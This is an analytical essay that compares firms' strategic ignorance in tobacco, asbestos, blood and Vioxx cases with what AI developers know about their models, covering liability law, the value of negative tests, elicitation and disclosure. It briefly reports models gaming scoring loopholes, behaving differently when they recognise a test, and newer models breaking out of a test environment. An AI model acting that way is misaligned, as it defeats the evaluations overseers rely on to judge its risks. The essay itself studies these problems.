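*The California Report*, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in 2024, applies these histories to "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the companies developing these models know more about their capabilities and risks than anyone else, much as cigarette makers knew more about cigarettes. They conclude from the tobacco case that governments should require transparency early and also need independent checks, because a company can distort evidence that is already public. In their view, the history of oil companies suggests that outsiders should assess the risks and that policymakers should take simulations seriously before the harm occurs.

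They also say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies. They note that many AI companies have acknowledged the need for transparency and published safety frameworks, but say it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises. This caution seems right, because a company may know much more than the public without deceiving anybody, and the case against the cigarette makers rested on what they did with their knowledge.

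The comparison is also incomplete, because Bommasani and colleagues concentrate on research that the tobacco companies did and then hid or contradicted, and give less attention to research that the companies agreed not to do. A transparency law would have forced Philip Morris to publish its nicotine results, but it could not have produced the experiments the company avoided by closing the laboratory.

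## Genuine uncertainty and the limits of testing

A firm that says it is unsure may be telling the truth, unlike the cigarette makers, who spread doubt that they mostly did not share. Firm C ran the best available cancer test on its solvent and found no evidence that it causes cancer. The firm still cannot be certain that the solvent is safe, and how much it has learned depends on how likely the test was to detect a carcinogen.

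### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a solvent causes cancer. If a firm gets a clean result from a test that detects 90% of carcinogens and never gives a false alarm, the chance falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2%. But if the test detects only 30% of carcinogens, a clean result lowers the chance only to 15%, and the firm knows little more than if it had not tested the solvent.

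The number of people in a study also limits what it can rule out. If n people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people has the reaction, the drug could still cause it in nearly one user in 1,000.

A study can also be done too early to detect harm. The Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) describes a 1945 survey that checked insulation workers in US Navy shipyards for asbestosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling asbestos dust. The researchers found only three cases and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had done the job for less than ten years, and doctors usually cannot diagnose asbestosis until 10 to 20 years after exposure begins. In a 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers in New York and New Jersey, almost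 half had signs of the disease.

Sometimes a firm has no direct way to test for a defect. In the 1980s doctors knew that blood transfusions infected some patients with a form of hepatitis, but nobody had yet identified the virus, now called hepatitis C, so no laboratory could test donated blood for it. According to expert evidence in the Queen's Bench Division case *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the first test caught about 90% of donations infected with one strain but only about 30% of those infected with the others. Blood services could also have used "surrogate" tests, which detect other signs that a donor may be infected. A firm that claims it had no way to test should therefore have considered indirect methods.

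Unlike the blood services, the manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons did not know what to look for. They began selling these gases as refrigerants in the 1930s because the gases did not burn and were not very toxic. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, first suggested in 1974 that the gases destroy the ozone layer. A firm cannot plan a test for a hazard that nobody has imagined. It can only monitor for a wide range of problems after the product goes on sale, for example by recording every illness among users instead of just the ones it expects.

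### The state-of-the-art defence in the United States

American manufacturers can often escape liability for a danger that nobody could have discovered when they sold the product. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence, and Massachusetts adopted a version of it in the breast implant case. *Borel* shows how much a manufacturer must do before it can claim that a danger was undiscoverable.

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before the trial. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968.

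The Fifth Circuit accepted that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers that are reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable. But it held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, who keeps up with the science and does not wait for others to report a danger. One witness testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects on people were published before 1935. The defendants had a duty to test their products, but none had ever studied how its insulation affected the workers who used it, or measured whether those workers were breathing more dust than the recommended limit. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturers.

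Even with these conditions, the defence has a weakness, because an industry that does little research keeps the state of the art low. The New Jersey Supreme Court made this point in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), another asbestos case, when it refused to allow the defence, partly to give manufacturers a reason to invest in safety research. Two years later, in a drug case, the same court confined that ruling to its circumstances. Most American courts still excuse manufacturers for undiscoverable dangers.

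### Development risks in Europe

A 1985 European directive on defective products has a similar defence, which lawyers call the development risks defence. The directive makes producers pay for harm from defects even if they were not careless, but it excuses a producer who proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice established that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the producer knew or what its competitors did. The one limit is that the knowledge must have been "accessible". An adviser to the court gave the example of a discovery that a researcher in Manchuria publishes only in a local journal in Chinese, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. The European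 Commission had complained that Britain's version of the defence would excuse any producer who had met the ordinary standards of its industry, but the judges dismissed the complaint because British courts could still interpret the law correctly.

The adviser also thought that a single scientist's isolated warning could make a risk foreseeable. That rule is harsh on a firm that has read the warning, disagrees with it and turns out to be wrong.

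The hepatitis case, *A v National Blood Authority*, went further. In it, 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued the authorities that supplied the blood. The authorities argued that they could not have discovered which bags were infected, at least until a test existed. Mr Justice Burton ruled against them because they knew that some bags carried the infection and, in his view, the defence protects producers only against unknown risks. Once a risk is known, a producer supplies the product at its own risk, even if it cannot find the faulty items and has no choice but to keep supplying hospitals. Patients had not been warned and were entitled to expect clean blood.

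The judge was deciding who should pay for the infections, so his ruling does not mean that the blood authorities were dishonest, or even careless. In case a higher court disagreed with him about the defence, he also considered whether the authorities could have done more, and found that they could have used surrogate tests from March 1988.

Burton also suggested, without deciding, that unpublished research inside a company's laboratory might be as inaccessible as the Manchurian journal. This makes sense for a competitor's research, but it would be absurd to let firm A, which hid its own positive cancer test, claim that nobody could have known. The better reading is surely that research in a firm's own files counts as accessible to that firm.

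### The new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It keeps the development risks defence but makes several changes that affect firms with missing evidence.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a manufacturer that can still update a product as controlling it. According to the preamble, such a manufacturer has to show that the defect could not have been discovered while the product was under its control, so it can no longer rely only on what scientists knew on the launch date.

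Another concerns evidence. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. This works well against firm A, but firm B cancelled its cancer test and has no result to disclose. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely and technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. A customer of firm B would still need some evidence that the solvent was a likely cause, but not the full proof that only the missing study could have supplied.

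The directive also covers software, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. It excludes free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm the behaviour causes. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses or discrimination.

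Countries have to write the directive into their own law, and many are late. By late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, and five had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself and may have to rely on the old national law.

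The defence will also vary between countries, because the directive lets them restrict it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Merck and Vioxx

Merck began selling the arthritis painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding because they block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. Merck designed Vioxx to block only the other enzyme. Some pharmacologists worried from the start that this might make blood clot more easily.

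The VIGOR trial, which Bombardier and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000, compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems. But 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. The full count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.

No patients in VIGOR took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen makes blood platelets less sticky, as aspirin does, and aspirin protects some people against heart attacks.

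A different trial, APPROVe, answered the question in 2004. It compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people, mainly to find out whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other serious clotting problems, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year. Naproxen could not explain this difference, because the comparison was with a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

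#### Was Merck uncertain, wishful or concealing?

There is a fair case that Merck was genuinely uncertain. VIGOR's result rested on only 24 heart attacks, naproxen's effect on platelets was real, and a pooled analysis by Merck's scientists and consultants had found no clear excess of heart problems with Vioxx compared with a placebo. Merck gave the VIGOR results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. It was also running placebo-controlled trials that could prove it wrong, and it withdrew the drug within about a week of learning APPROVe's result.

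One reason to suspect wishful thinking is that, to explain 20 heart attacks against 4, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of them, far more than aspirin usually does. In *The Lancet*, Jüni and colleagues (2004) pooled the available studies and estimated that naproxen lowered the risk by about 14%. They also argued that the danger of Vioxx was visible in the combined trials by the end of 2000. When Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, first saw the VIGOR figures in March 2000, he wrote in an email that the heart problems were "clearly there". He later accepted the naproxen explanation, a change of mind that may have been honest but was also convenient.

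The *New York Times* reported in 2004 that in May 2000 Merck executives had discussed a trial designed to measure the heart risk and decided against it. According to a slide for the meeting, there was "no compelling marketing need" for one. Merck relied instead on trials it was running for other purposes. This looks like strategic ignorance, though a weaker case of it than firm B's, because those trials could and did reveal the risk.

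The evidence of concealment concerns what Merck told other people. The published VIGOR paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks. In 2005 the journal's editors complained that at least two of the authors had known about these three months before publication. The authors replied that they had happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. The FDA had received the full figures before publication. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), using documents from lawsuits, reported that by April 2001 a Merck analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems had found 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. They wrote that Merck did not give the FDA that analysis promptly, and instead sent figures that made the difference look smaller. Merck denied acting improperly.

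The public statements are harder to defend. In May 2001 Merck issued a press release about the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". The FDA called this claim "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter that September. Even if Merck believed the naproxen explanation, it knew that nobody had proved it.

On balance, Merck seems to have been genuinely unsure in 2000 about what caused the heart attacks, too ready to accept the explanation that suited it, and misleading about how much doubt remained. The courts never decided which of these best described its conduct as a whole. Juries reached different verdicts, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the injury claims without admitting fault.

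### Signs that a firm is honestly unsure

Outsiders can rarely tell what a firm is thinking, but they can check whether it looks as hard for harms as for benefits. Merck enrolled more than 8,000 people in a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but never ran a trial designed to measure the heart risk. VIGOR's researchers also counted stomach problems for about a month longer than heart attacks. There may have been an innocent reason for the difference, but an evenhanded firm would have counted both for the same period.

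A firm that is honestly unsure should also be willing to describe what its tests left out. The shipyard researchers of 1945, for example, warned that their survey did not show what a worker might breathe over many years, and that steady exposure to heavy dust would have produced considerably more disease. The asbestos makers later relied on the survey in court, although the warnings at its end offered little reassurance. Firm C could similarly publish its result with a note that it tested rats for two years and did not study pregnant animals.

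Outside review of the data is useful because outsiders have less reason to favour a comforting explanation. An outside safety board monitored APPROVe and recommended stopping it. The Alzheimer's analysis, by contrast, became public through lawsuits. Firms sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a recipe or patients' privacy, but they can usually still show the data to a regulator or to independent scientists who promise confidentiality.

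What the firm does while it waits for an answer may be the most telling sign. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its drug causes heart attacks, it can tell doctors so, advise against giving the drug to people with heart disease and pay for a study. It need not withdraw a useful product over every suspicion. But warnings are easy to issue, and a firm can hide a serious suspicion among 50 trivial ones. Under the preamble to the new European directive, a manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

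A small firm might fail some of these checks because it is poor or disorganised, and a cunning firm could fake most of them. Expensive signs, such as funding a large independent trial and promising in advance to publish the result, are harder to fake.

### When a firm may stop testing

No firm can run every test. A manufacturer of solvents could always test more rats, try another species or run a longer study, and a critic could accuse it of avoiding any test it didn't run. So firms need a rule for when to stop. The Fifth Circuit gave a loose one in *Borel*, where it held that research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved".

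A more exact version compares the cost of a test with the harm that it can be expected to prevent:

expected benefit = p × d × H

Here p is the chance that the product has the hazard, d is the chance that the test would detect it, and H is the harm that the firm could prevent if it found out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a solvent causes cancer, a test costs $2 million and detects 60% of carcinogens, and a warning would prevent harm worth $500 million. The first test has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 0.6 × $500 million, or $15 million, so the firm should run it. Each clean result then makes the hazard less likely and the next test less valuable:

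| Test | Chance of hazard beforehand | Expected benefit | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | $15 million | Yes |
| Second | 2.1% | $6.2 million | Yes |
| Third | 0.8% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.3% | $1.0 million | No |

The firm can stop after three clean tests. If the solvent later turns out to cause cancer, the firm will have been unlucky rather than negligent or strategic.

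The table is accurate only if each test has an independent chance of catching the hazard. If rats are immune to a chemical that causes cancer in people, every rat study will miss the hazard. A different kind of test, such as a study of exposed workers, would then be much more useful than another rat study. The rule also cannot help with a hazard that nobody has imagined, because nobody can estimate p for it.

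H has to include the harm to everyone, not just the firm's own losses. A firm that counts only the lawsuits it expects to lose will stop testing too early, since many injured customers never sue. The cost of a test should also include the benefits people miss if it delays a useful product. Delay was a weak reason not to test Vioxx after VIGOR, because Merck could have run a heart trial while continuing to sell the drug with a clear warning.

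By this rule, Merck had a strong reason to run the trial. The difference between the rates in APPROVe was 0.72 serious clotting problems per 100 patients per year, or about 7,200 a year per million users. Nobody had that figure in 2000, and ordinary users may have faced a different risk from APPROVe's patients. But even a 10% chance of a risk that large would mean 720 expected cases a year per million users, and millions of people were taking Vioxx.

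A firm that wants to stop testing has an interest in making p and H look small. It can make its decision more credible by writing down both estimates, and the reasons for them, before it sees the next result. A firm that never made the estimates will struggle to prove that it had a good reason to stop, even though the decision may have been sensible.

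## What AI developers can know about their models

Merck designed Vioxx to block one enzyme, so its scientists had some idea where to look for side effects. A company that builds a large AI model knows less about where to look, because nobody designs the model's abilities one at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a vast amount of text while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting what comes next. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer sets tasks such as writing code, and the program adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned a good score.

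The developer chooses the text, tasks and scoring used in training, but no specification lists what the finished model can do. An engineer can look up every weight and still not know whether the model could find a flaw in a bank's software, so the practical way to find out is to test the model.

A developer also can't test a few of a model's abilities and infer the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged". Leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. A person who can answer such questions can surely count objects too, but the same inference is unreliable for a model, so a developer has to test for each dangerous ability separately.

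### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A capability is something a model can be brought to do, even if it doesn't do it by default. Researchers call this process elicitation, and it can include writing better prompts, supplying tools such as a web browser, allowing more computing time for each question or giving the model extra training.

A test of a model gives a lower bound on its ability. Similarly, if a high jumper clears 1.8 metres on a wet morning in borrowed shoes, we know she can jump at least that high, but not what her best is. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to safety tests, because testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do.

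Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, and a model that refuses every question about nerve agents will fail an exam on them, even if it could have answered correctly. People keep finding ways around refusals, and anyone who can download a model's weights can often train the refusals away. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to test both the version they sell and one that doesn't refuse.

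A model's test score is not a reliable lower bound on its ability if its training data included the answers or if it found a loophole in the scoring. Bengio and colleagues say that models now find such loopholes more often.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and the score depends on how many moves this takes compared with human players. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a figure from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup in November 2026. It scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

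The setups differ in their harness, the software around the model. The standard harness carries only the model's notes to itself from one move to the next. The adapted harness also carries over the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history of a long game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much the model works on a problem before it answers:

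| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester who used only the standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%. The 17.5% run also cost more, at $38,166 compared with $18,817 for the 99.9% run.

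The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to OpenAI's use of the higher figure. The objection is reasonable if the purpose is to compare companies' models on equal terms, which is why ARC Prize keeps a standard harness. It is much weaker when the question is whether a model is dangerous. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever harness works best, so the developer needs to know about that one.

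### Abilities that turned up late

ARC Prize's results for 9 July 2026 scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. Twenty days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness had been throwing away the model's reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings to fix this, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

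OpenAI already used both settings in its own products, but it says the low score puzzled it at first and that similar low scores had surprised it before. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said that ARC Prize and OpenAI had discussed at length how best to test OpenAI's models, and he welcomed the company "starting to figure out the answer". Both the company that built the model and the specialists who tested it needed time to find out what it could do.

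OpenAI looked for a fault because the score was disappointing. A developer whose model does badly on a test of bioweapons knowledge has less incentive to look for one, because a low score is good news, so the same faulty harness could go unnoticed for much longer.

The wrong setting can hide most of a model's ability at a task. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that anyone can download. Qwen's score on a 500-question maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. But the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% when somebody ran it with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. With that mode on, it had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems, and the edit had mostly stopped the repetition. When the experimenters tried the same thing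 on a small Google model that rarely repeats itself and apparently lacked the ability, its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

Extra training can improve a model much more than a change of settings. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 has 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. On a similar index from the research group Epoch AI, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress.

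So much training separates GPT-4o from o3 that it would be odd to say GPT-4o could already do whatever o3 can. But a developer that plans to keep training a model should expect a negative test result to go out of date quickly.

### What "we found no evidence" is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that its new model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and then a test for this comes back negative. The calculation is the same as for a clean result on a solvent. If p is the chance beforehand, d is the chance that the test would detect the ability if it were present, and the test never gives a false alarm, then the chance that the model has the ability after all is:

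p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model has some ability, and the developer's test for it never gives a false positive. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 0.12/0.52, or about 23%, when the test detects the ability 80% of the time, but only to 0.48/0.88, or about 55%, when it detects it 20% of the time. In the second case, the developer can truthfully say that it tested for the ability and found no evidence of it, even though the model is still more likely than not to have it.

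Seven independent negative results from the test that detects the ability 20% of the time would lower the probability that the model has it to about 24%, nearly as low as one negative result from the test that detects it 80% of the time. But if all seven attempts use a harness that discards the model's reasoning, they will probably all miss the ability, just as repeated rat studies would miss the danger of a chemical that harms only people.

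Real tests can easily be this unreliable. If the pass mark on ARC-AGI-3 were 50%, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at three of the six effort levels in the standard harness and passed at all six in the adapted one. Tests that involve people can also be too small to detect a real effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments in which novices simulate some of the steps of a biological attack, with or without a model's help. If each group had 20 novices and the model raised their chance of success from 10% to 25%, the expected result would be five successes with the model and two without it. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the study might well report no clear effect.

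A developer can get some idea of how likely a test is to detect an ability by running it on a model already known to have that ability. If the test misses the ability there, a negative result on a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Readers also need to know how a test was done to judge a negative result. Bowen and colleagues criticise Meta for saying only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from one of its models, without saying whether the version it tested had its safeguards on.

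Some developers have chosen more informative words. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The tests may not have demonstrated that danger either, so the companies might have been able to say "we have no evidence" and be literally correct, but "could not rule out" makes it clear that the question is still open.

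Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. They say that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because evidence arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

### Why computing power is a poor guide

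A developer cannot work out a model's abilities from the amount of computing used to train it, though it knows that figure before anyone has run a test. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used to train the company's Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many had used "considerably less". A commenter there pointed out that "most" would still be accurate if the largest models had used more than 10²⁶.

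McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, if training a model takes 10²⁶ operations one year, training an equally capable one takes only about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next. Anyone who judged the second model by the computing used to train it would badly underrate it. McCandlish still considers computing an important foundation for AI research. It is probably a better guide to capability when a company compares models it trained in similar ways at about the same time.

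Developers can measure a model more directly by its pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that Anthropic can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137 to o3's 149, according to Kaplan's figures in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

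A company could also worsen a model's loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be worse at predicting ordinary text but hardly less dangerous.

### What developers know without a decisive test

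A developer has better grounds than anyone else for an estimate like the 60% in the cyberattack example. The developer can start with the trend. If the best models have gained 14 points a year, it needs a good reason to expect its next model to gain nothing.

Trends sometimes break. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. An overall index also can't show which abilities a model will gain. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every available measure tracks something related to capability rather than capability itself, so an extra point need not always represent the same improvement.

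Earlier models and partial successes can make the estimate more specific. Suppose one model completes four of the ten steps in a simulated cyberattack, and its successor completes eight. Both fail the test, but a developer that found the second failure reassuring would be fooling itself. Results within a single test can also be a warning. GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness rose at every step from low effort to maximum, so a tester who stopped at medium, where it scored 38.6%, had reason to suspect that the model could score higher.

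Developers also use their models inside the company, sometimes before the public can. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing several figures, including how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. Daily use can reveal abilities that official tests weren't designed to detect. An engineer who sees a model repair a security hole that the whole team had failed to fix has evidence of what it could do to other people's software. But the company benefits only if the engineer tells the people who assess the model's risks. At GM, facts about the ignition switch took years to reach the people who needed them.

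Even people with good inside access can remain uncertain. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain.

Readers of that assessment knew even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Developers are therefore usually less uncertain than the public, and a company that says "nobody knows" may be describing the public's uncertainty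 rather than its own.

### Which ignorance a developer can avoid

Some ignorance is unavoidable. A developer can't test for an ability that nobody has imagined, or use an elicitation technique that hasn't been invented yet. Failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, however long the developer searches. Evidence can also remain ambiguous even when the developer wants to know the answer.

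A developer can easily find out what its model does with the settings its customers use. The most expensive GPT-6 Astra run in ARC Prize's table cost just under $50,000, which is little for a company that can afford to train such a model. The developer can also test a version that doesn't refuse, try more than one harness, check that its tests detect an ability in models known to have it, and ask its staff what they have seen. If it does none of this, whatever its motive, it has chosen to leave a negative result as weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

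The stopping rule for solvents is useful in harder cases, where tests take months or need scarce experts. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the developer could prevent $100 million of harm if it found out in time. Better elicitation that raised the detection rate from 20% to 80% would have an expected benefit of 0.6 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $36 million. The developer should pay for it if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay. If the chance that the model has the ability were only 1%, the expected benefit would be $600,000, and the developer could reasonably spend the money on something else.

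A developer's ignorance may be unavoidable at release but avoidable later. When someone finds a better way to elicit abilities, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can retest it and add restrictions if the results are bad. A developer that has published the weights can also retest the model, but it can't recall the copies, so it has more reason to test thoroughly before release. In either case, a negative result from July is a poor basis for saying "we have no evidence" in December if a much better test came out in September and the developer never ran it.

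## What AI developers have tested, skipped and disclosed

A developer can find out much of what it doesn't know about a model by testing it well, but outsiders learn only what the developer publishes. If they find no result for a dangerous ability, the developer may have withheld the result, run a poor test or never tested for it. Several large companies have disclosed too little for outsiders to tell which.

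### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of companies' testing is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own documents. It also sent each company a survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

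No company got better than a C+ overall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in risk assessment, the area that includes testing. Meta got a D+ in that area and xAI a D−, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The table shows where the institute found published tests of each company's flagship model for dangerous abilities and tendencies.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Automating AI research | Deception and misalignment | Manipulating people |
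|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | None found | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, not presented as a risk test | None found | None found | None found |
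| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Two developers can both say they tested for a capability but have done very different amounts of work. For Grok 4.1's hacking ability, xAI reported results on two benchmarks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on a set of hacking challenges, attacks on 15 simulated networks and an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software. Three outside organisations also tested it.

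Even the leading companies left gaps in their testing. The Future of Life Institute found no controlled trial of whether any of these flagship models helps people to cause harm, and no independent review of any company's own safety tests. Anthropic had run such trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on its successor, and OpenAI has not mentioned one since GPT-5. These trials are slow and expensive, so a company might reasonably skip them for a small upgrade. But small upgrades add up, and a company that skips the trial each time could end up relying on one done on a much weaker model.

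OpenAI and Google DeepMind said the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after "some period of broad internal use". Those tests came before the public release, but too late to prevent any harm the model might have caused during that internal use.

In its safety document for GPT-5.5, OpenAI made a statement similar to firm C's "we have no evidence". The company wrote that it did "not currently have evidence" that the model had the misaligned tendencies or the autonomy to do things like sabotage its research. OpenAI had looked for such evidence and found the model "slightly more misaligned" than earlier ones, but not severely so. An outside tester, Apollo Research, found no substantially higher risk. Because OpenAI described its tests, readers can judge how well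 they support the statement. However, the statement was soon out of date, as newer OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that July.

#### What the index cannot show

"None found" can mean that a company ran tests but did not disclose them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to assume companies' reports are truthful. Z.ai confirmed to the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and what they tested is unknown. China also had no binding national rules on assessing the most serious risks, which gave its companies less reason to publish.

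The grades are less reliable than the facts they are based on. The reviewers used no fixed weights, and one of them founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text. All the leading companies have released newer models since June, so the index is better evidence of their habits than of what they now know.

### Results that arrived late

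Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. It published a short card about three weeks later and fuller results after that.

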